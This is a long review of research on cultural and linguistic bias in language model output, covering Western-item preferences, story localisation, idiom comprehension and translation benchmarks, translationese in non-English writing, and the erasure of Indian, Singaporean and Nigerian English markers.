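Suppose 50 Arab dishes and 50 Western ones could fill the gap, which makes 2,500 pairs. If the model assigns the Western dish a higher probability in 1,000 of them, the score is 40%. A model that correctly used the sentence's context should score close to zero.

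Most of the 16 models scored between 40% and 60%, even when the sentence needed something Arab. They did about as badly on sentences with no cultural clue, so the Arab setting made little difference. Choosing at random would give 50%, so these scores don't mean that the models nearly always favoured Western items. Models trained only on Arabic also had high scores, perhaps partly because Arabic text often discusses Western subjects. Of the six collections of Arabic text that Naous and colleagues examined, Wikipedia was the most skewed towards Western items.

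CAMeL is now mainly of historical interest, since the models it tested include GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several that predate chatbots. Its successor, *Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025), covers nine Asian languages. It tested four open models, including Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, using sentences from social media and 19,530 items. The scores were mostly between 30% and 40%, meaning that the models favoured the local item in 60% to 70% of pairs. This is better than chance but poor for sentences in which only a local item makes sense. Qwen did best in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, so a developer's location or choice of training text may matter.

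Other parts of Camellia don't show a general preference for the West. When the researchers swapped different items into the same sentences and asked about the mood, Llama and Google's Gemma tended to link Western items with negative feelings. Models were also often better at picking out Asian items than Western ones from a longer passage. A model can therefore assign a higher probability to a Western dish without treating it more favourably.

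The score also overstates how often a reader would encounter the problem. It compares every item with every other, but a model writing a sentence usually picks from its most probable words. A model might rate a rare Marathi dish as less probable than lasagne but a common Marathi dish as more probable than either, and so write the common one. Because "Western" covers both Europe and North America, the score also cannot distinguish a US default from a tendency to choose Italian food.

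### Items in texts that models write freely

For *MAKIEVAL*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to write texts of about 50 words in which someone has dinner, reads a favourite book, listens to music or does another everyday activity. The prompts were in 13 languages, and most mentioned one of 19 countries or regions or used a personal name common there. They collected 500 texts per prompt. GPT-4o-mini then picked out the dishes, books and other items, and a program looked them up in Wikidata, a public database that often records where something comes from.

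This let the researchers measure how specific the items were, how many different ones appeared, how many came from the right country, and how closely the lists matched across languages. Variety was lowest in English texts about an American with a favourite book, where the book was *To Kill a Mockingbird* in 499 of 500 texts.

The average number of different items in a set of 500 texts varied a lot between models. It was about 37 for Llama 3.1 8B and about 15 for DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. Prompting in the country's language raised the average only slightly, from 23.6 items to 26.5, with many exceptions. When the same request was made in two languages, the larger models' lists overlapped by about a fifth.

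When the prompt named no country, Llama's texts tended to include items from countries where people speak the prompt's language. English was an exception, with only 0.4% of the items in its English texts traced to the United States, compared with 3.8% to Italy. This could reflect a real tendency in the model, but it may also come from the database, which is more likely to give a country for lasagne than for a sandwich. If so, the method will overlook American references that are so common that people don't think of them as American.

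Naming a country had the strongest effect in English. Naming Japan raised the share of Japanese items by 22 percentage points in Llama's English texts, compared with 13 in its Japanese texts. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that models use their cultural knowledge better when prompted in English. But someone in Osaka writing about dinner may have no need to mention sushi, and texts for foreigners usually mention more national dishes than texts for locals. The higher count could reflect better knowledge or a more touristic view, and the method can't distinguish between them.

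### Retelling three Indian traditions

A story can have all the right names and still lose the style of the tradition it comes from. For *Which India Survives Translation?*, Rathore (2026) had Claude Sonnet and Gemini write 54 short pieces in three Indian traditions with little in common, then used embeddings to compare the pieces with English translations of the originals. The traditions were the epic of the cattle-protecting hero Pabuji, which priests in Rajasthan sing in front of a painted scroll; Sangam poetry, classical Tamil poems of love and war; and Bengali folk tales.

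For both models, the pieces were closer to their own tradition than to the other two, so the models had not merged everything into one Indian story. Average similarity, on which 1 means the same direction, was 0.55 to 0.66 for their own tradition and 0.41 to 0.56 for the others. Some of the match may be shallow, because the prompts named Pabuji and his region, and a piece that repeats those names will look more like the epic whatever its plot.

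Rathore also compared each model's pieces across traditions and found similarities between 0.52 and 0.66, which Rathore interpreted as partial homogenisation. That may be right, but the paper includes no corresponding figure for the original texts, so readers can't tell how high 0.66 is. Each model's pieces would also be somewhat similar simply because they are short texts written by the same model.

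The models' output seemed less faithful to the traditions when the prompts were in Indian languages. Similarity fell from 0.73 to 0.47 when Pabuji was requested in Hindi instead of English, and from 0.67 to 0.39 when a folk tale was requested in Bengali. The fall was smaller for Tamil. But Rathore compared the Hindi, Tamil and Bengali pieces with English translations, using an embedding model trained mainly on English, so even perfect pieces might have scored lower. Rathore acknowledges this, and also ran no significance tests. A fair test would need the originals in their own languages and readers who know them.

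### What a count of references misses

Suppose an American mathematics problem has Emma selling lemonade outside her house and asks for her profit. A model could call her Ayesha, change the lemonade to lassi and price it in rupees, and an auditor would record three localised details. The problem would still assume that a child can set up a business on the pavement and keep the money. Deep adaptation would mean asking whether children do this where the pupils live, and perhaps writing a different problem that uses the same arithmetic.

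In *TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025), 108 annotators from 71 places in India read 540 stories that six models had set in the annotators' own cities, towns or villages. They marked faults in 88% of the stories, with an average of about five per story. The faults included spelling mistakes and lapses of logic as well as cultural errors, and the stories were supposed to be about 1,000 words long, so the result is less bad than it sounds.

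An item count would have missed many of the cultural faults, or even scored them as successes, because they involved Indian items in Indian stories. In the smaller study that produced the categories, one story said that every South Indian household makes filter coffee, and a reader replied that many prefer tea. Another story used "rangoli", a general Indian word for floor decoration, where people in Kolkata would say *alpana*. In a story set in Kerala, the heroine meets a temple priest named Father Thomas, although "Father" is a title for Christian priests.

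Stories with more items were not reliably better. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the most, about 87 per story, and annotators found its stories the easiest to relate to. But stories by Aya, a model designed to be multicultural, had about 70 items and came last, while Llama's had 46 and did fairly well.

Avoiding local detail can make a model look more accurate. Annotators marked an average of 0.8 cultural inaccuracies in each English story, but only 0.4 in each story in the languages with the least digital text. Bhagat and colleagues note that the stories in those languages also had fewer cultural items to get wrong. The quality of the language in these stories was much worse, and they had about four times as many faults overall as the English ones.

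A list of the names and dishes in a model's stories doesn't show how the model portrays its characters. The portrayal can be stereotyped even when the names are correct. Naous and colleagues had models write Arabic stories about people with Arab or Western names. The models more often described characters with Arab names as "poor" and those with Western names as "wealthy". Several of the Arab characters were born into a poor and modest family.

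Plots can repeat in the same way. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had GPT-4o mini write 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries and territories. The Norwegian stories had fjords and forest spirits, and a Ghanaian one had village elders and traditional dances, but most of the stories had much the same plot. Someone in a small town or village, often just back from the city, finds that people are losing touch with their heritage, organises a festival or something like it, and brings the community together. The stories had almost no romance and toned down real conflicts.

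Rettberg and Wigers suspected that the model would apply American plots to other countries. The American stories do follow the same plot as the others, and it also resembles the Hallmark channel's made-for-television films. But they asked the model only for a "potential" Norwegian or Ghanaian story and gave no subject except nationality, which makes a story about heritage more likely. They also closely read only the stories from selected countries and used a single small model. Their evidence that the stories are alike is convincing, but the plot's American origin is still a guess.

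Shallow adaptation sometimes shows in the absence of local details. *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* describes what Claude suggested when asked in Romanian how to honour an elderly relative who had died. It gave sensible general advice but left out the customs that many Romanian Orthodox families would think of first, such as the *parastas*, a memorial service, and *coliva*, a sweet dish of boiled wheat. An audit that looks for foreign items would miss this omission. When asked in Romanian to describe a rainy city, the same model wrote of umbrellas coming up like mushrooms after rain, which the assessor recognised as a Romanian comparison. Only one person judged both answers, but the difference suggests that a model can sound local in one task and generic in another.

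Values are harder still to count, and Zhao and colleagues say that their method was not designed to test them. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compares the morals that people and models gave for the same stories in several languages. Nearly all the models' morals were more alike across languages than people's were. For one story, the word "justice" appeared in 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals and in 7 of Gemini's. Two small models varied more than people did, but probably because the morals they wrote were poor. The comparison does not identify whose values the models were repeating, but unlike most of the other audits, it includes human answers to the same stories, so the stories themselves cannot explain why the models' morals were more alike.

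## Tests of how models understand, translate and use idioms

Idioms are harder to count than names or dishes, because the same words can be an idiom in one sentence and a literal description in another. In the invented sentence "He slipped on the wet floor and kicked the bucket," the last three words could mean "died", but the wet floor makes a real bucket more likely. To interpret the sentence, a model has to use both the idiom's meaning and the context. A model that writes such a sentence also has to account for whether its reader will know the idiom. Researchers have tested in many languages whether models can interpret idioms and use context, but they have hardly studied which idioms models use in their own writing.

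### Knowing an idiom and noticing a literal use

*Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026) presents MIDI, a test built from 2,278 idioms in 18 languages and dialects, not including English. Chinese, Japanese and Russian are high-resource languages, which have a lot of digital text to train on. Indonesian, Vietnamese and Emirati Arabic have a moderate amount. The other twelve, including Yoruba, Kazakh and Moroccan Arabic, are low-resource.

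For each idiom, native speakers wrote a sentence that used it figuratively and, where possible, another that used the same words literally. GPT-5 drafted short dialogues of both kinds, and the native speakers corrected them. Models then had to choose the phrase's meaning from the figurative meaning, the literal meaning and two wrong answers. In a separate test of memory, they had to pick the figurative meaning without a sentence or dialogue. Random guessing would score 25% on either test.

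| Model | Languages | Figurative meaning, no context | Figurative use in context | Literal use in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | High-resource | 97.8% | 97.0% | 35.2% |
| | Medium-resource | 94.4% | 97.2% | 76.8% |
| | Low-resource | 84.0% | 86.7% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | High-resource | 98.8% | 98.6% | 40.2% |
| | Medium-resource | 97.7% | 99.2% | 72.1% |
| | Low-resource | 92.5% | 94.8% | 52.9% |
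| Mixtral 8×7B | High-resource | 76.8% | 79.4% | 67.0% |
| | Medium-resource | 53.6% | 57.9% | 80.7% |
| | Low-resource | 43.4% | 35.7% | 60.1% |

GPT-5.2 was familiar with nearly all the Chinese, Japanese and Russian idioms, so a lack of knowledge can't explain its 35.2% score on literal uses in those languages. It seems to have defaulted to the figurative meaning even when the context called for the literal one. Almheiri and colleagues measured this tendency by giving models an idiom without context and only its figurative and literal meanings as options. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the figurative meaning more often, by 79 percentage points. Mixtral, an older open model, chose the two about equally often and had the best scores on literal uses.

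Those scores don't necessarily mean that Mixtral uses context better, because a model that always picked the literal meaning would get every literal item right and every figurative one wrong. Averaging the literal and figurative scores makes more sense. On that measure, Mixtral leads in the high-resource languages, with 73% against 69% for Gemini and 66% for GPT-5.2. In the low-resource languages it drops to 48%, probably because it doesn't know enough of the idioms, while the two commercial models stay above 72%.

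The questions themselves may cause some of the trouble with literal uses, because someone who asks what "kick the bucket" means usually wants the figurative meaning, even just after a story about a real bucket. But native speakers who answered questions on a tenth of the idioms in nine languages averaged 94%, so most people understood which meaning was expected. In Russian they scored 99%, while the best commercial model scored 65%. The human check did not include Chinese, which supplies nearly half of the high-resource idioms, so it is unclear how fair the Chinese questions were.

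GPT-5.2 scored highest in the medium-resource languages, at about 90% overall, compared with 66% in the high-resource ones. Almheiri and colleagues suggest that the training text for the medium-resource languages may be cleaner, or that their questions include fewer literal uses. A third of the medium-resource questions are literal, compared with half of the high-resource ones, because none of the Vietnamese idioms and only about half of the Indonesian ones have a literal use.

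This difference is enough to explain why the nine models averaged 61% in the medium-resource languages and 59% in the high-resource ones, since the gap almost disappears if literal and figurative questions count equally. For GPT-5.2, however, equal weights would lower the medium-resource score only from 90% to 87%. It scored higher in the medium-resource languages mainly because it did much better on their literal questions. Some of the high-resource questions may have been faulty, since Almheiri and colleagues warn that the literal option may fit the dialogue but not the sentence, especially in Japanese.

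Missing knowledge is a bigger problem in low-resource languages. GPT-5.2 identified 84.0% of figurative meanings in these languages with neither an example nor an English definition, and 95.6% with both. This is a fairly easy test of reasoning, because a model given the definition only has to match two versions of the same meaning. The test also left out literal uses, so it can't show whether a model would use reasoning to reject the familiar meaning when it doesn't fit.

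Almheiri and colleagues also steered the internal states of two small models towards recall or towards reasoning. Both directions helped, which they take as a sign that recall and reasoning are hard to separate. But the average gains were at most 1.3 percentage points, even though they reported the best-performing layer for each task and language.

For ordinary explanations, the failures on literal uses matter less than they appear to in the table, since few people use phrases like "kick the bucket" literally. They matter more when a model edits text. If a teacher asked it to remove idioms from a recipe, it might flag "a piece of cake" where the phrase refers to actual cake.

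### Memorised idioms and guessable ones

A model might understand an idiom because it has memorised the phrase or because the words give a clue. To compare the two, Kim, Shin and colleagues built MIDAS, a set of 64,660 idioms in English, German, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Turkish (*Memorization or Reasoning?*, 2025). They counted an idiom as memorised if a model could supply its last word, such as "lining" after "every cloud has a silver". They then tested whether the model knew the idiom's meaning with a five-option multiple-choice question. They asked each question three times, with the options in a different order, and gave credit only if the model was right every time.

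GPT-4o scored 91% in English and 72% in Turkish. In English it scored 96% on idioms it had memorised and 90% on others, and in Turkish 86% and 72%. Memorisation helps, but GPT-4o also understood most of the idioms it could not complete. This is limited evidence of reasoning, because people can also know what an idiom means without recalling its last word.

Some idioms are easier to guess than others. A silver lining on a dark cloud suggests something good in a bad situation, but nothing in "kick the bucket" suggests death. Kim and colleagues had the models rate, from 1 to 5, how far each idiom's meaning follows from its words. GPT-4o's English ratings averaged 2.69 for idioms it got right and 2.09 for those it got wrong, and the same pattern appeared with every model and language. They conclude that models partly infer the meanings of idioms from their words. But the models were given the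 correct meaning before rating it, and a model may rate an idiom higher because it has already learned what the idiom means.

Examples in context also helped, most of all in Korean and Turkish, where the models knew fewer idioms to begin with. Telling the open model Qwen2.5-32B to reason step by step improved its scores in Korean and Turkish but lowered them in the other four languages. A related model with extra training in reasoning did better in all six.

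Kim and colleagues tested whether including an idiom's meaning in the prompt helps models use and translate it. They chose Korean and Turkish idioms that Qwen2.5-32B and another open model, Aya Expanse, had failed in all three trials. When asked to write a sentence with each idiom, the models captured it better if the prompt included its meaning from MIDAS. Translations into English were also better with this meaning than with one generated by GPT-4o. The gains would probably be smaller for a typical idiom, since the models had failed all of these.

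GPT-4o scored the sentences and translations, and it also needed the idioms' meanings. Its scores for the sentences had a correlation of 0.78 with people's scores when it was given the meanings, but only 0.11 when it wasn't. A model that doesn't know an idiom is unlikely to judge reliably whether another model has used it correctly.

### Three ways to translate an idiom

A translator can render an idiom word for word, paraphrase it, or replace it with an idiom from the target language. Khan and Akter (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Urdu Idioms*, show all three with a sentence about a woman who has just heard sudden news. The sentence uses the Urdu idiom *haath pair phool jaana*, literally "hands and feet swell up", to say that she panics. Khan and Akter had Gemini 3 translate the sentence with several prompts.

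The word-for-word translation was "Her hands and feet swelled up." The sentence is grammatical but loses the idiom's meaning. It also sounds like a description of an allergic reaction, so the reader has no reason to suspect an idiom.

The paraphrase was "She lost her composure and couldn't think straight." It keeps the meaning but drops the image of swollen hands and feet. It isn't quite plain English, because "think straight" is close to an idiom itself. Gemini gave its plainest version, "She suddenly became extremely nervous," when the prompt asked for natural wording and the cultural meaning. Most learners of English could follow that, but it weakens the original's panic to nervousness.

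When the prompt asked for an equivalent English idiom, Gemini wrote "She completely freaked out." This is as short and lively as the original, but it loses the image of swollen hands and is too casual for many kinds of writing. A reader in New York will understand it at once, while someone who learned English at school in Cairo may find it no easier to understand than the original image. An equivalent idiom is a form of localisation, so it works only for the readers the translator had in mind.

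Khan and Akter also told Gemini to find an English equivalent and translate that back into Urdu. It returned a plain Urdu sentence meaning that she became panicky, with no mention of hands or feet. One example is weak evidence, but it shows how an idiom can disappear when a text is translated through English, even if each step preserves the meaning.

Word-for-word translation doesn't always fail so badly. Another of their examples is an Urdu sentence that calls a salary, compared with the speaker's expenses, a cumin seed in a camel's mouth. They give "a drop in the ocean" as the English equivalent. Their sample rating gives the bare phrase "Cumin in a camel's mouth" only 2 out of 5, with the lowest mark for meaning. In the full sentence, though, a reader could probably work out that a tiny amount is going to something with a very large appetite, because the seed relates to the camel as the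 salary does to the bills, whereas swollen hands have no such relation to panic. A writer who wants to keep the camel could also add a few words of explanation, which would make the sentence longer but keep both the meaning and the image.

Khan and Akter tested the prompts on 4,000 sentences, half in Urdu script and half in the Latin letters that people often use online. A program called XCOMET scored the translations from 0 to 1. For Urdu script, the average was 0.66 with a plain request to translate and 0.72 with a request to preserve the cultural meaning. For Latin letters, the difference was only 0.01. Three native speakers rated 1,000 translations, all from the cultural prompt, so their ratings can't be used to compare the two prompts. The study also has no overall comparison between paraphrases and equivalent idioms.

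Automatic scores need particular caution here. Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026), in *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation*, tested 21 scoring systems on translations of English idioms into nine languages. In one French pair, the literal version says that someone will pay "when pigs fly", and the idiomatic one says "when hens have teeth", as French speakers do. For most of the systems, the researchers compared the average scores for the two kinds of translation:

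> preference ratio = average score of literal translations / average score of idiomatic translations

A ratio above 1 means that the system rates a literal translation of the English idiom above an equivalent idiom in the target language. One version of XCOMET had a ratio above 1 in eight of the nine languages and reached 1.92 in Italian. Only three of the 21 systems rated the idiomatic version better in every language: two versions of Google's MetricX-24 and the language model Gemma 4 31B. If the same bias affects translations into English, XCOMET may have understated the benefit of Khan and Akter's cultural prompt. Researchers also use such scores to choose between candidate translations, so a biased system could lead them to select literal translations of English idioms.

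Whether an idiom can be translated word for word depends partly on whether the two languages share it. "Break the ice", for example, works word for word in both Spanish and German. In *CLIX*, Gluck, von der Wense and Pacheco (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to translate English idioms into these two languages with no context. Annotators judged 42% of the Spanish translations and 48.5% of the German ones unnatural. About half of the natural translations were word for word, and most of those were idioms that already existed in the target language. Learning to translate "break the ice" may therefore not help a model translate other idioms.

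Gluck and colleagues focused more on explaining idioms to language learners than on translating them. Two native speakers gave the best model's Spanish explanations an average of 4.78 out of 5 for accuracy. The model still made some mistakes, such as taking "one's flesh and blood" to mean a person's human side rather than their family. However, explaining an idiom doesn't require finding an equivalent one, and GPT-3.5 is now a very old model.

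Advertising is harder to translate, because a joke doesn't work if it has to be explained. In *Be My Cheese?*, Van Doren and Holland (2025) had people rate 87 chatbot translations of marketing emails, covering three chatbots and 20 languages. Idioms and puns were the most consistent source of errors. The chatbots turned "the cat's meow", which is high praise, into the German *Katzenjammer*, which also refers to a cat but suggests misery. A Swedish version did much better, replacing the pun "feline good" with a phrase that means "purr with joy". Most languages had only three ratings, too few to rank the languages, but the examples show that a model can find a good local equivalent in one email and miss an obvious problem in another.

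### Do English idioms turn up in other languages?

The closest evidence comes from *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2026), which compares human and machine translations from English into 54 languages and regional varieties. It combines six measures, such as how closely the words line up with the English, into an index from 0 (very free) to 1 (very literal). Human translations scored 0.582, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.594, and the Qwen3 models scored between 0.611 and 0.623. The index covers word choice and grammar as well as idioms, so these scores don't show how many idioms the models carried over.

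When the researchers asked models to keep improving their own translations, the translations generally became freer. Gemma's later attempts were freer than the human translations. The models therefore seem able to move further from the English wording than they do on the first attempt. *Lost in Literalism* (2025) reports a similar improvement after revision and attributes the literal first drafts to supervised fine-tuning.

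Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot also had the models edit human translations. Human editors were slightly more likely to change a literal passage than a free one, while the models were slightly less likely to. The researchers call this a fundamental misalignment, but the strongest correlation was only −0.105, which accounts for about 1% of the variation. The models rewrote 87% to 99% of passages, and most models made the text freer more often than they made it more literal. These results are not strong evidence that models replace local idioms with English ones.

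All of these translations began with an English text. When someone asks a question in Turkish, the model has no English sentence to copy, and an answer written directly in Turkish could contain more English idioms than a translation, or hardly any.

### How often models use idioms in their own answers

Comprehension scores don't measure how often a model uses idioms in its own answers. A model that can correctly explain "a ballpark figure" could use the phrase in every answer about prices, or never. Direct evidence on usage is very scarce. There seem to be no published counts of idioms in ordinary chatbot answers, and no tests of whether a model uses fewer of them when the reader is clearly still learning the language.

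*AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) describes collections of English and Czech text that models wrote to match standard collections of human writing. In the English one, "a testament to the" appears 163 times per million words. The phrase is rare or absent in the output of base models, so instruction tuning probably encourages it. The paper suggests that such phrases spread when developers train one model on another's text. Idioms could spread in the same way, but nobody has shown that "off base" or "ballpark figure" does. Unlike these idioms, "a testament to the" is a stock phrase whose meaning a reader can more or less work out from its words.

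Models use plenty of figurative language when asked for literature. *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025) reports similes in all 100 of the texts that GPT-4.1 wrote. This finding may not apply to idioms or to explanations. The study is more useful as a warning about method. Its researchers planned to have Claude and GPT-4o identify the figures of speech, but the two models were inconsistent, so people did it instead. A large automatic count of idioms might have the same problem.

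MIDI also contains a little evidence about how well models use idioms. When GPT-5 drafted MIDI's dialogues, native speakers had to rewrite nearly everything in Yoruba, Minangkabau and Emirati Arabic. A model that can pick an idiom's meaning from a list may be unable to use the idiom in natural conversation. Models can do better in languages with more digital text, as Claude did when it compared umbrellas to mushrooms in Romanian.

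Models can also remove idioms on request. *Progressive Document-level Text Simplification via Large Language Models* (2025) prompts a model to replace difficult expressions for beginners, giving the example of changing "piece of cake" to "easy". This doesn't show whether the model would avoid idioms without being asked, such as when a beginner asks about vaccines.

A proper count of idioms would require asking models and human writers the same everyday questions in several languages, with some of the questions in a learner's wording. Native speakers would then mark the idioms in the answers and separate local ones from those translated from English. Some translated idioms would be easy to spot, such as "Ese nombre no toca una campana", a word-for-word Spanish version of "That name doesn't ring a bell" that would puzzle a Spanish speaker. Others have been in the language so long that speakers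 might disagree about whether they are still foreign.

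## Comparisons of model text with native writing

Most sentences contain no idiom, but they can still sound foreign. Swedish writers, for example, tend to prefer *något fånigt hände* ("something silly happened") to *en fånig sak hände*, the word-for-word version of the English "a silly thing happened". The word-for-word version makes sense in Swedish, but such phrases are more common in translations from English than in original Swedish texts. Linguists call these traces of another language translationese. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) points out that they don't necessarily make a translation bad.

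One such sentence is weak evidence of who wrote it. To find out whether a model has the habit, researchers collect texts by native speakers, have the model write about the same subjects, and compare how often words and sentence structures occur in each collection. The subjects have to match because an article about football and one about tax use different words whoever writes them. Two collections of native writing also differ slightly, and researchers can use that difference as a baseline for the comparison.

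### An English "accent" in French and Chinese

Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, asked six open models to describe 3,722 subjects that were popular on the English, French and Chinese Wikipedias. They then compared the descriptions with the Wikipedia articles. Their measure of vocabulary is called the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

> divergence = ½ D(P, M) + ½ D(Q, M)

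P is each word's share of the native text, Q is its share of the model's text, and M is the average of the two. D(P, M) adds up p × log₂(p/m) over all words, and D(Q, M) does the same with q. The result is 0 if both collections use every word equally often and 1 if they have no words in common.

In an invented example with only two words, the French *mais* ("but") and *cependant* ("however"), native writers use each half the time, while a model uses *mais* 10% of the time and *cependant* 90%. The averages are 30% for *mais* and 70% for *cependant*. D is then about 0.13 for the native text and 0.17 for the model's, and the divergence is the average of the two, 0.15. A reader would see nothing wrong with any single *cependant* and could detect the overuse only from the totals.

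| Language | Native text compared with native text | Six models compared with native text | Average of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 23.1% | 23.3% to 30.4% | 26.6% |
| French | 24.3% | 28.7% to 38.4% | 32.2% |
| Chinese | 25.9% | 33.3% to 41.0% | 37.0% |

On average, the models were about 4 percentage points above the baseline in English, 8 in French and 11 in Chinese.

To compare sentence structure, Guo and colleagues use a program that turns each sentence into a tree showing which word depends on which. They count the matching pieces in pairs of trees, then check whether a model's sentences resemble native ones as much as sentences within each collection resemble one another. The models did poorly even in English, with divergences of 13.6% to 22.2% against a baseline of 3.5%. The influence of English on other languages can't explain this gap, and the comparison also picks up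 habits that models have in every language.

Some patterns in the Chinese that Meta's Llama 3.1 wrote are better evidence of English influence. English needs "and" between two adjectives in phrases such as "blue and white", while Chinese often leaves it out. In samples of 40,000 word sequences, the pattern with the conjunction appeared 37 times in native English, 4 times in native Chinese and 22 times in Llama's Chinese. A passive pattern, as in "he was named", appeared 175, 10 and 56 times respectively. Guo and colleagues chose these patterns as illustrations, so the counts don't show how much of the total divergence comes from English.

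Qwen1.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the highest divergence of the six models on both measures in all three languages, including Chinese. Guo and colleagues suspect that the Qwen models learned from too much machine-written text.

### Does the text resemble a translation?

Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, tested whether model text in English, German, Spanish, Greek and Pashto resembles translation, which is a narrower question than whether it differs from native writing. They trained a program to distinguish original text from human translations, using European Parliament speeches for the first four languages and Wikipedia articles for Pashto. The program used features such as sentence length, the order of parts of speech and the frequency of small grammatical words, and ignored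 subject matter. It was right more than 99% of the time in the first four languages and 87.5% of the time in Pashto.

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B then continued parliamentary speeches from their first sentences, or wrote Wikipedia openings in Pashto. The program classed 60.2% of Gemini's German texts and 37.6% of Llama's as translated, although neither model was asked to translate. In Spanish, the figures were 56.6% and 34.7%. The program also classed some of the models' English as translated. When Valentini and colleagues repeated the test with speeches confirmed to be by native speakers, the program found little or no translationese in English, and classed 18% to 26% more of the German texts as translated.

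The models' Greek and Pashto looked less translated than their German and Spanish, even though the models were trained on far less Greek and Pashto. Valentini and colleagues suggest that the German and Spanish training text may include more translations from English. Guo and colleagues had found a larger gap in Chinese than in French, which they linked to Chinese being more distant from English. Both results can be true, because a model could write very odd Pashto that doesn't resemble a human translation, and so score low on this test without writing naturally.

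One result suggests that the program's classifications sometimes reflected a model's quirks. When Llama wrote in English and Google Translate turned the text into Spanish, the program classed it as translated less often than text that Llama had written directly in Spanish. Llama's Spanish texts used the article *el* less than half as often as human ones, which may have led the program to misclassify them.

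Native readers often missed the traces of translation that the program found. The German reader classed none of Gemini's sentences as translated. But readers saw single sentences, while the program had passages of about 2,000 words and word pieces. Each of the readers' percentages is also probably based on only seven or eight sentences. Some of the traces are very hard to see. For example, German originals use *auch* ("also") more often than translations do, and the models used it at a rate closer to that of translations. The models mostly avoided rarer giveaways such as *äußerst* ("extremely"), perhaps because the people who rate answers during training notice them.

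Kunz and colleagues tested 16 small models on Swedish translations of 600 lines of English film dialogue, checking whether each model gave a higher probability to an older program's translation or to a more idiomatic human one. Without the English line in the prompt, the models preferred the human version 46% to 58% of the time, which is close to even, although the paper describes a strong bias toward translationese. With the English line, the figure fell to between 32% and 49%, so seeing the English pushed the models toward more literal Swedish. A larger model, GPT-5, produced translations as good as the human ones in about 40% of cases and better ones in 6%. The annotators had deliberately picked lines that were hard for machines, choosing ones that the older program translated badly.

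Later work therefore supports Guo and colleagues' main claim that models write less naturally outside English, but the cause is still uncertain. A model might work out its answer in something like English, or it might imitate the translations in its training text. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) provides some support for the second explanation. In its blind comparisons, people found a model trained on native text more fluent in five of six languages than one trained on translations, though some languages may have had as few as 20 judgements.

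### Rewriting Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English

The models add traces of English when they write in other languages, and they also remove regional features from English itself. In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) measured this removal with a list of 108 markers of Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. The list includes words such as "prepone" (to move something earlier), grammatical patterns such as "discuss about", and what the study calls pragmatic markers, such as "Respected Sir" and the Singaporean "lah", which express politeness or the relationship between two people.

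The researchers found 624 uses of these markers in emails, social media posts and news articles, and had five small open models rewrite the texts. In their main example, "Kindly do the needful & revert back at the earliest" becomes "Please complete the task & respond promptly". The table shows the results of prompting the models to make the texts more professional and grammatically correct.

| Type of marker | Share lost |
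|---|---|
| Pragmatic | 71.5% |
| Grammatical | 56.3% |
| Vocabulary | 37.1% |
| All | 53.1% |

The paper's headline figure, an average per text over all three prompts, is much lower, at 10.26%. The paper doesn't explain why this differs from the 53.1%, but it is probably because the average includes texts that had no markers to lose. There were 1,490 texts, including 539 in American English, so at least 866 had no marker. Navneet and colleagues write that they excluded such texts, but their sample sizes include them. For a writer who uses these expressions, 53.1% is the more useful figure.

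The average loss per text was 11.56% with the "professional" prompt, 9.34% with a prompt that asked only for better clarity and grammar, and 8.21% with one that also asked the model to preserve "cultural voice & regional expressions". About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from switching to the plainer request, which didn't mention culture. Forcing the models to copy the marked words reduced the loss more, by 47% in a trial with 200 texts.

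A model can also keep an expression but lose its social meaning. For example, it may keep "kindly" in a sentence where the word no longer expresses respect for a superior. With the preservation prompt, the share of cases in which Mistral-7B did this rose from 8% to 23%. No speakers of these varieties judged the results, so this finding depends on the researchers' own reading. The study also lacks a comparison with human editors, who would surely have changed "discuss about" too if asked to correct the grammar.

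A model asked to write in a particular variety of English can produce a caricature. In *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (Ugwuanyi, Mair and colleagues, 2026), the linguist Maria Kuteeva describes asking ChatGPT to put an academic abstract into Nigerian English. The result was full of Nigerian Pidgin, a separate language that no Nigerian academic would use for an abstract in English. Christian Mair, another contributor, calls this a standardisation paradox, in which models' formal English becomes more American while their versions of other Englishes become more exaggerated. Esther Airemionkhale, a Nigerian doctoral researcher who got a similar result from another chatbot, is more hopeful and considers even the confused version a step toward visibility.

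Models also underuse British English, even though it has dictionaries and prestige. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) had ten models answer questions in about 50 words and used a program to class each answer as American or British. When the prompt asked for English, 66% to 79% of answers were American. When it asked for British English, 30% to 51% were still American for seven of the models, and 63% to 70% for the other three, which were among the smallest. The program mistakes about one in ten British news passages for American ones, so its errors probably explain only some of the American answers to the British English prompt.

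### Is this just language change?

Languages have always borrowed from one another, and many German and Swedish speakers read English every day. If their own writing has become more like English, a model that writes the same way may reflect current usage. Writers may also want their regional expressions removed. Iker Erdocia, who took part in the discussion with Kuteeva and Mair, says these tools can particularly help multilingual researchers who have to meet journals' expectations.

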